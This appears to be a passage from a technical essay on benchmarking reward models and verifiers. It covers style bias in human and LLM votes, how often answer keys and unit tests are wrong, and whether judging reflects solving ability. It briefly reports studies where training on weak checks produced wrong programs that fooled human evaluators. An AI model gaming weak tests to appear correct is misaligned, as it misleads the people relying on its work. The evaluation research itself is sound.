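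Chatbot Arena's votes show the same tendencies at a much larger scale, though without an experiment. LMSYS, the organisation that then ran the site, ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model one strength in place of a score for each response. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), its researchers added a term for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

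Here β is the strength of each model, z is a list of differences in style between the two responses, and γ is the weight voters appear to give each difference. The difference in length is first divided by the total length of the two responses. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as 33% between responses of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 2% between responses of 500 and 520. After rescaling, length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold type each had a weight of about 0.02 or 0.03. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. Even this small advantage affected the rankings. With style taken into account, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

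LMSYS acknowledges that the weight for length may partly reflect quality, since a worked explanation makes a response both longer and better. Citations are a clearer case, because one that doesn't support the claim beside it is of little use to a reader. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to classify the citations in about 800 conversations as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Irrelevant citations had almost the same weight in the votes (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29).

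*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When judges rated separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict, LLM judges' ratings improved, particularly on factual accuracy, but crowdworkers' ratings did not improve significantly. This suggests that the crowdworkers couldn't spot the errors, rather than that they saw them but gave them little weight.

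Style can also decide a vote without doing any harm. Participants in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared an AI system's annotations with a person's. They agreed with both about equally on individual sentences, but 43.9% preferred the AI's annotations as a whole and 23.4% preferred the person's. The study attributes this preference to style and structure. Tan and colleagues allow for this by ranking style last among their priorities.

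Replacing human voters with LLM judges doesn't remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge and instruction-following.

### What changes a verifier's verdict?

If the answer to a problem is 7/4, a verifier will accept 7/4 whether the response sounds confident or hesitant. Frick and colleagues call such labels "naturally unbiased by response style". This is true of the verdict on each response, but not of the set of pairs, because right and wrong responses can still differ in style on average. In MBPP-Plus, for example, right and wrong programs differ in length.

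A check that tests too little can also fail in much the same way as a hurried person. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program during training if it passed the two simplest unit tests. They chose this check to imitate the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with a student's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. The full set of tests, about 34 per problem, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the students' verdicts. Training on the two-test reward produced the wrong programs that students approved so often.

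Wen and colleagues also trained models on the full answer keys. These models became more accurate, and their wrong responses misled people much less often than those of models trained on the imperfect rewards. On the passage questions, though, their explanations remained unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure, because the reward depended only on the final choice. A thorough verifier therefore avoids the voters' bias towards persuasive responses if the answer key is right, but it does not reward good explanations.

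### Cost, repetition and fresh questions

Answer keys also take less work than human votes, because one reference answer can be used to mark any number of responses. People would need more than 13,600 hours to mark the 81,760 responses in Frick and colleagues' test if they spent ten minutes on each, the time limit for the students in Wen and colleagues' study. Expert votes also require a lot of organisation. *SciArena* (2025) recruited 102 researchers and trained each of them for an hour to collect 20,832 votes on responses about scientific literature.

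A verifier will also give the same verdict on a response next year, but people's judgments may change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines many months of Chatbot Arena votes, including votes on model versions that never changed, and reports that people's standards have risen. Higher standards don't necessarily change which of two responses a person prefers, but they make old and new votes harder to compare.

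Testers can replace questions that have leaked into training data. Tan and colleagues took their reasoning and mathematics problems from LiveBench, which publishes new questions every month. They suspect that leaks help explain scores of up to 97% on the reasoning part of the first RewardBench, since developers often train reward models on one of its sources. Testers can also replace votes, and Frick and colleagues point out that they could collect a new set from Chatbot Arena at any time.

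Finally, a verdict based on an answer key doesn't depend on the voters' tastes. Search Arena's voters favoured responses that cited technology sites and social media over those that cited Wikipedia, and a different group of voters might not. Taste still affects the choice of questions. For example, a test made of exam problems reflects what examiners think is worth knowing.

Human annotators can also use an answer key. For *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with science or engineering degrees saw the reference answer beside the two responses. They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie. This way, they don't have to find the mistake unaided, but the method works only for questions that have a reference answer.

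### When style is part of the request

Style, which the argument so far treats as a distraction, is sometimes what the user asked for. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) classified Chatbot Arena responses by tone and found that cheerful ones usually beat neutral ones. Very negative responses also did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. They suggest that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where a polite response would be a failure. A statistical correction for tone would discount part of what these users wanted, and an answer key can't judge the responses because such requests have no correct answer.

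The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook argues that style is inseparable from the information itself. A bestseller can retell a familiar story, and users would still get some value from RLHF if it only made language models more fun. An answer key supplies information that voters lack on hard science questions, but when voters write their own requests for a joke or a gift idea, they have information that no key contains.

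Defenders of answer keys can reply that a test can be useful without covering everything. An eye test measures very little of what makes a good driver, but people who fail it shouldn't drive. Similarly, a reward model that scores wrong answers above right ones will push a policy towards wrong answers, even if it scores humor well. This is a good reason to set a minimum standard for any reward model that will score factual or technical responses, but a weaker reason to rank reward models by their results, because an eye test can't show which of two people with good sight drives better.

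## How often is the answer key wrong?

A test made of checkable pairs counts every passing response as right and every failing response as wrong. Let α be the share of passing responses that are actually wrong, and β the share of failing responses that are actually right. In audits from 2025 and 2026, α and β each ranged from under 3% to more than 25%, depending on the subject and the checker.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports error rates at the low end. Its verifier uses separate code for each mathematical statement to check proposed counterexamples. One of the researchers checked 177 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with 2 of the 101 acceptances and 2 of the 76 rejections. That gives an α of 2.0% and a β of 2.6%. Few testers can write separate code for every question, though, and general-purpose checkers often do worse.

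### Mathematics: the same answer in another form

A maths checker has to find the final answer in a response, put it into a standard form and compare it with the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested these steps by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were the math-verify library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the answers. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real responses don't vary in the same proportions as Xin's rewrites, so these figures are better evidence of how a checker can fail than of how often it does.

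The four checkers accepted wrong answers less often. One accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it passed 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. The other three rejected every answer that was off by one.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found the same imbalance in responses that language models had actually written. More than 99% of the responses that their three rule-based checkers passed were right, so α was below 1%. But the checkers rejected 14% of right responses on average. For instance, such rules treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers. On general science questions, one checker rejected more than half of the right responses.

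The 14% is a share of right responses, whereas β is a share of failing ones, and the two can be far apart. Let n be the share of right responses that the checker rejects and p the share of all responses that are truly right. If no wrong response passes, then

$$\beta = \frac{np}{np + (1 - p)}$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones on problems from MATH, one of the benchmarks in PPE. If a policy solves half of the problems, about 9% of the answers this checker rejects are right (β). If the policy solves 90% of them, β rises to about 48%, because the policy makes fewer mistakes for the checker to reject. A checker that is good enough for a weak policy may therefore be a poor one for a stronger policy.

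In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured β directly. They took 226,000 responses that a widely used checker had marked wrong and asked two language models to mark them again. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the responses were right, and a manual review of 200 of these confirmed all but one. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary words in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and notation.

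A language model can compare answers more flexibly than a set of rules. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 responses, half of them right, and had at least two people label each one. A checker is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and has to say whether the response is right; guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Type of answer | math-verify (rules) | gpt-oss-120b (language model) |
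|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 98.0% |
| Expression | 75.6% | 94.8% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.2% |
| Text | 51.6% | 91.4% |
| All | 67.0% | 95.9% |

The rules were hardly better than guessing on answers in words. If math-verify accepted no wrong answers of this kind, it must have rejected about 97% of the right ones. The language models had trouble with answers that contain several values, and sometimes rejected a response because it listed them in a different order.

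Yan and colleagues also made a harder set of 1,000 responses on which language models had disagreed. The best checkers scored 87.9% on it. Math-verify scored 76.0% and GPT-4o scored 72.6%, but both were only slightly better than a checker that rejected everything, which would have scored 70.9% because 709 of the responses were wrong.

Language models more often err by accepting wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some LLM judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. A tester who replaces rules with a language model may lower β and raise α.

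Neither kind of checker can make up for a wrong reference answer. Good figures on how often reference answers are wrong are harder to find, because most audits count bad references together with bad comparisons. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a model's answers that had been marked wrong, which found that 16.4% were correct. The causes included incomplete reference answers and failed comparisons.

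### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A response can also match a correct reference answer by accident. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a response whose working arrives at X = −11 but whose final answer is 10. The response passes because the reference answer is also 10. That label is correct for someone who only needs the number, but wrong for a pupil who will copy the method into an exam. For the pupil's purposes, α is higher than an audit of final answers would suggest.

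Jia and colleagues measured how often a model that answers questions about images gets the right answer with reasoning that doesn't support it. RLVR raised the model's accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of right answers that a language model judged to be unsupported also rose, from about 3% to about 12%. When those answers weren't counted, accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%.

The share may be higher on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, where lucky guesses are common. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) used a language model to audit 105 GPQA responses whose individual steps had already passed a check. The model rejected the reasoning in 25 of them, although the answer matched the key. This is weak evidence, since no person checked the verdicts and those from different auditing models hardly agreed. The disagreement does suggest that nobody yet has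 a dependable way to label reasoning at this level.

### Code: tests that are too weak or too narrow

Unit tests can check only the cases someone thought to include. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues describe a short program meant to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't keep its order. It passed every test in HumanEval, then a standard benchmark. Their project, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. Models' success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed, and two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT overtook it. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong.

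MBPP-Plus, which supplies PPE's programming tasks, comes from the same project. Its tests are much more thorough than the original three or so per task, but they also misjudge some programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) audited 2,821 programs, written by a small language model, that passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others presumably failed because the task left the tested behaviour open or because the tests themselves were faulty. The audit covered only programs on which the two sets of tests disagreed, so β for MBPP-Plus as a whole is probably much lower than one half.

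The largest recent audits concern repairs to real software. In SWE-bench and similar collections, a language model gets a bug report from an open-source project and must write a patch, which is a change to the code. The checker then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of this kind, and found that at least 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models rejected it and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% remained undecided, so the true α could be well above 26%.

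Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had screened. The method adds tests for code that the original tests never ran and for plausible wrong patches that they accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Efforts to lower α can easily raise β, however. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first enforced details of the reference patch, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

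The developers' own tests often have this fault too. One SWE-bench task is to stop a form from crashing when someone enters a very large year. The test also requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which is not in the bug report. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for such tests. The models caught 89% of the tasks already known to be faulty and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be sound. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder collection. The 30 best systems solved, on average, 88% of the unflagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 31% of the flagged ones.

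Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Some of the patches that passed are probably wrong, because loosening a test can let bugs through. When the researchers forced the same change on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher rate on flagged tasks still suggests that a large share of the patches that had failed on them were correct.

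OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers manually reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model couldn't solve consistently. They also found many errors, with serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name, and others checked for repairs that the task didn't request. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark. The rate is higher among the 138 because good models keep failing faulty tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken.

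These rates don't carry over directly to tests of reward models, because those mostly use short problems. Building pairs also removes some of the faulty tasks, since a prompt with no passing response can't supply a checkable pair. In SWE-Gym, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved, so many of the worst tasks would drop out. This doesn't help with weak tests, which accept wrong patches. Between 19% and 36% of the passing patches were wrong, whether the model solved a task often or rarely.

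### Facts: keys that age or leave room for dispute

A checker grades against whatever answer is in the key, but that answer can go out of date or be only one of several good ones. A key that gave Saturn 146 moons was right in 2024 but out of date in March 2025, when astronomers announced another 128. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" could refer to men's cricket, women's football or men's rugby, each with a different winner. Geographers still disagree about whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer, partly because they disagree about where the Amazon begins.

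Factual answers are also harder to match by rule. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 45.4% of the answers to a large set of college exam questions were simple enough for a rule-based check, compared with 60.3% of the answers to a set of school maths problems. They used language models to grade the rest. Given an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored above 0.88 for agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This is good evidence that the two models read the keys in the same way, but not that the keys are correct, so the score can't be turned into an α or a β. To estimate those, people would have to check the keys against current sources.

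Agreement between language models is less reassuring when the models also supply the facts, as they do for the factual part of RewardBench 2. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading LLM judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes, so a second judge's agreement may add little to the first judge's verdict.

### What the errors do to a score

Let a be the reward model's true accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the right response when exactly one of the two is truly right. Wrong labels create pairs in which both responses are right or both are wrong. Suppose the reward model is equally likely to choose either response in those pairs, and the verifier makes its errors independently. There are then four kinds of pair.

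| Passing response | Failing response | Share of pairs | Chance that the reward model prefers the passing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | (1−α)(1−β) | a |
| Right | Right | (1−α)β | ½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | α(1−β) | ½ |
| Wrong | Right | αβ | 1−a |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the accuracy that the tester will measure:

$$M = a(1-\alpha)(1-\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\alpha(1-\beta) + (1-\alpha)\beta\right] + (1-a)\alpha\beta$$

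If α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, the labels are correct in 85.5% of pairs, both responses are right or both are wrong in 14%, and the labels are reversed in 0.5%. A perfect reward model matches the labels in all of the first group, half of the second and none of the third, so it scores 92.5%. A reward model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 68.4 + 7.0 + 0.1 = 75.5%.

The formula simplifies to

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

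The simplified formula shows that label errors pull every score towards 50% by the same proportion. With these rates, a true gap of 20 points between two reward models shrinks to 17, but their order stays the same. The formula also holds when the errors within a pair are linked, for example when a bad reference answer passes a wrong response and fails a right one. A tester who knew α and β could calculate a from M.

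The next table applies the formula to some of the audited rates. The maths row combines an α of 1%, the upper limit from Huang and colleagues, with the β from *TinyV*, although the two studies used different checkers. The row for software patches sets β to zero because the auditors had already removed the tasks whose tests they found too narrow.

| Labels | α | β | Score of a perfect model | Score of an 80% model |
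|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples to theorems | 2.0% | 2.6% | 98% | 79% |
| Maths answers, checked by rules | 1% | 38.5% | 80% | 68% |
| Software patches in SWE-Gym | 26.1% | 0% | 87% | 72% |

Label errors matter most for the best reward models. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, a reward model whose true accuracy is 80% appears to get 24.5% of pairs wrong, and faulty labels account for about three in ten of these apparent mistakes. At a true accuracy of 95%, the apparent mistakes fall to 11.75% of pairs, but nearly two thirds of them come from faulty labels. OpenAI's engineers found a similar pattern when they looked at the tasks that a strong model still failed.

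### When the errors don't average out

The formula assumes that the reward model's choices are independent of the verifier's mistakes. If a reward model is right in 80% of the correctly labelled pairs but agrees with the verifier in every mislabelled one, it scores 82.9% instead of 75.5% with the same α and β. A reward model that didn't share the verifier's mistakes would need a true accuracy of about 89% to match that score. The test can therefore rank the worse of two reward models first, and you couldn't tell from the scores that it had.

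Collecting more responses to the same questions won't fix errors in the answer key. A weak set of unit tests passes the same wrong program every time, as Zhang points out, whereas tests with random errors would sometimes fail it. Errors also cluster by question. PPE draws five pairs from each prompt, so one wrong reference answer can mislabel all five.

A reward model could acquire the verifier's errors in several ways, most directly by training on labels from the same verifier. If a developer labels programs with MBPP's original tests, the reward model will learn to rate some buggy programs as good, and a benchmark that uses those tests will count those ratings as correct. Answer format can also inflate the score. When a checker rejects a right answer because it is written in words, both responses in the pair may be right, and a reward model that favors bare numbers will gain a point that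 it should have had only an even chance of getting.

A reward model could also match a flawed answer key through memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description never mentioned, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. A reward model built on a language model with the same knowledge could recognise the developers' fix and prefer it to an equally good alternative, and a test of the reward model would count that as good judgement.

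A reward model that detects errors the verifier misses can lose points for correct judgments. For example, if it penalizes ChatGPT's program for returning an unsorted set, it may score that program below one that failed the tests, and it will lose the point. To find such cases, a tester has to examine individual pairs, preferably those where several strong reward models disagree with the label, and have someone work out the answer again without seeing the key.

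## Does a high score show good judgement, or the ability to solve the problem?

Even with a perfect answer key, we can't tell from a correct choice how the reward model made it. Suppose the problem is to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. One response gives 83 × 97 and the other gives 87 × 93. The reward model could factor 8,051 itself and pick the response that matches. It could multiply out each answer and reject 87 × 93, which equals 8,091. Or it could pick the response with more steps, which works whenever the correct response has more.

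A judge can earn the same point by solving the problem, checking the answer or following surface cues, but these methods aren't equally useful elsewhere. Someone who can't factor 8,051 by hand can still check a proposed factorization by multiplying, so checking works even for a judge who couldn't have solved the problem. Solving fails when the problem is too hard for the judge, and surface cues fail when right answers no longer look different from wrong ones.

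An LLM judge can write out its own solution to a problem before it compares the responses. A standard reward model produces only a score, so researchers have to infer from the pattern of its results whether it solves the problem internally.

### More time to think

Tan and colleagues ran o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable reasoning effort, as an LLM judge on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench. It judged 247 pairs correctly at low effort (70.6%) and 283 at high effort (80.9%). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise as 74.8% to 86.2%, because it gives the four subjects equal weight although some have far more pairs than others.

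The model's values presumably didn't change between the two settings, since it had more time to reason but no new information about what people want. Of the 36 extra pairs it got right, 20 were reasoning puzzles, seven were programming problems, seven were general knowledge questions and two were maths problems. The higher score is therefore not a sign of better alignment with people's preferences.

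On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer before analysing the two responses, and 50.9% with one that asked only which response was better. The first prompt encouraged solving, but the result doesn't separate solving from checking, since extra thought helps with both. Some of the gain may also come from steadier verdicts, because JudgeBench penalises verdicts that depend on the order of the responses.

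### Solving compared with judging

Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the JudgeBench questions directly, and compared their success rates with their scores as judges.

| Model | Solves, all | Judges, all | Solves, maths | Judges, maths | Solves, code | Judges, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
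| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The original table gives Llama's success rate in maths as 63.27%, which is impossible with 56 problems. That figure fits the 98 reasoning puzzles, so the two entries have almost certainly changed places, and the table here corrects them.)

For three of the four models, the overall rates for judging and solving are within two points of each other, and the four models rank in the same order on both tasks. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge a pair is closely tied to the ability to solve the problem. The evidence is suggestive, but a stronger model would probably do better at both tasks even if they had little to do with each other. Similar averages also don't show that the questions a model judges correctly are the same ones it can solve.

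In maths, every model did better as a judge than as a solver. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that errors in maths are relatively easy to spot, but guessing could explain it just as well. Suppose a judge can solve a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest. A random guess counts as correct about one time in four, so the expected score is

$$s + \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - s)$$

For GPT-4o, the formula gives 58.9 + 10.3 = 69.2%. Averaged over the four models, it predicts 67.2%, and the judges scored 68.8%, which is close enough that they might have done no checking.

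In programming, the models were much worse at judging than at solving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37 of the 42 problems but judged only 27 of the pairs correctly. This is probably because a maths problem usually has one final answer, so a judge that has solved it only needs to compare its answer with the candidates'. Two working programs can look completely different, so a judge that has written its own still has to go through both candidates to find the bug, and these models were bad at that. Forty-two pairs is a small sample, but all four models showed the gap.

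A second version of the test gives more evidence that judging is linked to solving. Tan and colleagues used the same method to build 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses instead of GPT-4o's. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Claude judged worse on the questions that it couldn't answer reliably. It may also be unusually bad at noticing the kinds of mistakes it makes.

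### What reward models inherit

All of this evidence concerns LLM judges. For trained reward models, the best evidence comes from varying the starting language model. Malik and colleagues did this while keeping the mixture of preference data the same. On the maths part of RewardBench 2, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6%, and one built on Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times larger, scored 69.9%. The difference is three of the 183 prompts, so it would be safer to call it a tie.

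The comparison with a Llama model of similar size is more convincing. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.7%, getting 18 fewer prompts right than the Qwen one. The Qwen model had almost no advantage on factual questions and did worse on safety, so it wasn't simply a better reward model. Malik and colleagues point out that Qwen's language models are strong at maths. But the size of the Qwen model's advantage depended on the preference data. It shrank to nine prompts with only one of the two datasets in the mixture, and to a single prompt with only the other.

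The Skywork-Reward-V2 models show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues trained all of them on the same 26 million preference pairs. The smallest, built on Qwen3-0.6B, scored 71.6% on the maths part of RewardBench 2, against 59.6% for a larger one built on Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama model scored higher on each of the other five parts. Among the models with about 8 billion parameters, the maths scores were nearly equal, at 77.0% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama.

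Reward models evidently inherit some mathematical ability, which would help them check answers as well as solve problems. On JudgeBench's maths pairs, the reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 87.5%, the same as o3-mini at high effort. Solving alone doesn't easily explain this score. Many of the problems come from competitions such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and such a small model seems unlikely to solve them about as often as o3-mini does without writing down any steps.

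The two scores aren't quite equivalent, because guessing gets 50% for a reward model and about 25% for an LLM judge. If each model judged some pairs correctly without guessing and guessed on the rest, the small reward model would have judged 75% of the maths pairs without guessing, and o3-mini 83%. On the reasoning puzzles, the figures would be 31% and 86%. The reward model may do better on maths because a wrong solution can contain a visible slip, while a wrong answer to a logic puzzle can look fine until someone works through the puzzle. It might also have learned a difference in style between right and wrong maths solutions, or have been trained on similar problems.

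### When style points the wrong way

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to expose the effect of surface cues, and their example about Schrödinger's cat shows how strong it can be. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66, above that of the correct explanation.

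RM-Bench measures this effect over many prompts. Style favours the right response in the easy comparisons and the wrong one in the hard comparisons. The results below come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper. The last two columns are rough estimates of how strongly correctness and style affect each model's scores.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Pull of correctness | Pull of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
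| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.94 | 0.81 |

The estimates use the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse. A share p of correct choices corresponds to a score gap of

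$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the first model in the table, this gives 2.08 on easy comparisons, 0.94 on normal ones and −0.32 on hard ones. The gap on normal comparisons, where style is equal, is the pull of correctness. Half the distance between easy and hard, 1.20, is the pull of style. Style outweighs correctness, so on hard comparisons this model does worse than a coin toss. It still isn't blind to substance, since it is right 72% of the time when the styles match. (The calculation treats all the pairs in a group as alike, which they aren't.)

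Newer models do far better on hard comparisons, mostly because they recognise right answers more often. From the first row to the last, the pull of correctness triples, while the pull of style falls by only a third. If style had kept its old pull of 1.20, the last model would still have scored about 85% on hard comparisons. That model still prefers elaborate responses, so this preference could matter again when correctness doesn't decide the choice.

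In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead changed how much style influences a reward model. They note that the longer response is the chosen one 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this imbalance. They estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's results on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, then retrained the model with the pairs reweighted to make it worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard comparisons, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones, and hardly changed on normal ones (70.6% to 69.1%).

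By the same rough calculation, the effect of style fell from 1.13 to 0.38, while the effect of correctness stayed between 0.8 and 0.9. The average doesn't show this change, because the overall RM-Bench score only went from 66.9% to 66.4%. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, so the result is weaker evidence that the model would resist cues that RM-Bench doesn't vary.

Matching the style of right and wrong responses doesn't remove every cue either. In RM-Bench's chat section, the plain-text versions of the wrong responses average 406 tokens, while those of the right ones average 351. A reward model that gives shorter responses higher scores could gain points there without detecting any factual errors.

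### The length rule in code

Always choosing the longer response agrees with 59.8% of the human votes that Frick and colleagues collected, but it gets only 31% of PPE's programming pairs right. A reward model that learned from such votes to favour length would therefore be at a disadvantage on programming pairs. This may explain why InternLM2-7B-Reward gets 73% of the maths pairs right but only 44% of the programming pairs.

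A preference for longer responses doesn't explain every low score, however. When people chose the shorter response, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward agreed with them more often than any other model tested, yet it scored 49% on the programming pairs. High scores are ambiguous too, because always choosing the shorter program would score almost as well as the best reward model. To find out whether a reward model detects bugs, a tester could compute its accuracy separately for the pairs in which the working program is longer.

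The choice of pairs can also introduce a cue. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges compare responses on separate qualities, such as clarity and detail, then fitted weights to predict each benchmark's labels from those comparisons. On RM-Bench, the predictions were almost perfect for several judges, which they attribute to clear differences in style. Style can't predict the labels over the full benchmark, because RM-Bench pairs every style of right response with every style of wrong one. But Cao and colleagues used only 1,146 of the nearly 12,000 comparisons, and their sample was presumably lopsided, for example with more short right responses than short wrong ones. Anyone who samples from a balanced benchmark needs to check that the sample is balanced too.

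### Is solving ability a flaw in the test?

There is a reasonable case for counting the ability to solve a problem as good judgement, unlike reliance on surface cues. A developer who uses a reward model to choose among 32 answers to a maths problem wants the right one, and doesn't care whether the reward model solved the problem or found the errors in the other answers. Tan and colleagues argue that judges need to reason better for this purpose, because drawing more samples from a policy is of little use if nothing can pick out the good ones. Checking an answer also takes knowledge of the subject. For example, a judge can't identify an invented scoring bonus in cricket without knowledge of how cricket is scored.

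The argument against is that people can infer too much from a high score. If a judge succeeds by solving the problem itself, its score is little evidence of how it would handle work beyond its own ability. Developers will need judges that can handle such work if their policies become better than their reward models. Solving also doesn't help with a request that has no single answer, such as whether to choose a gold or a silver necklace.

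Tan and colleagues see signs that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one. A reward model that Skywork built on Llama 3.1 8B in 2024 scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, while the Llama model itself, used as an LLM judge, scored 40.9%. Most of that gap arises because guessing earns a reward model a higher score than it earns an LLM judge. After the same correction for guessing as before, the scores are about 25% and 21%. Skywork's 2025 reward model, built on the same Llama model, is better evidence because it got about 79% of the pairs right, or 57% after the correction. A model of this size probably couldn't have solved that many of the problems, so some of its success must come from checking or from cues.

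Solving ability is a legitimate part of judging technical answers, and a reward model shouldn't lose credit for having it. The mistake is to let it stand for the rest. Suppose two reward models both have a correctness accuracy of 80%, and both are right on 95% of the pairs whose problems their underlying language models can solve. If the first can solve 60% of the problems, its accuracy on the others is

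$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60 \times 0.95}{0.40} = 57.5\%$$

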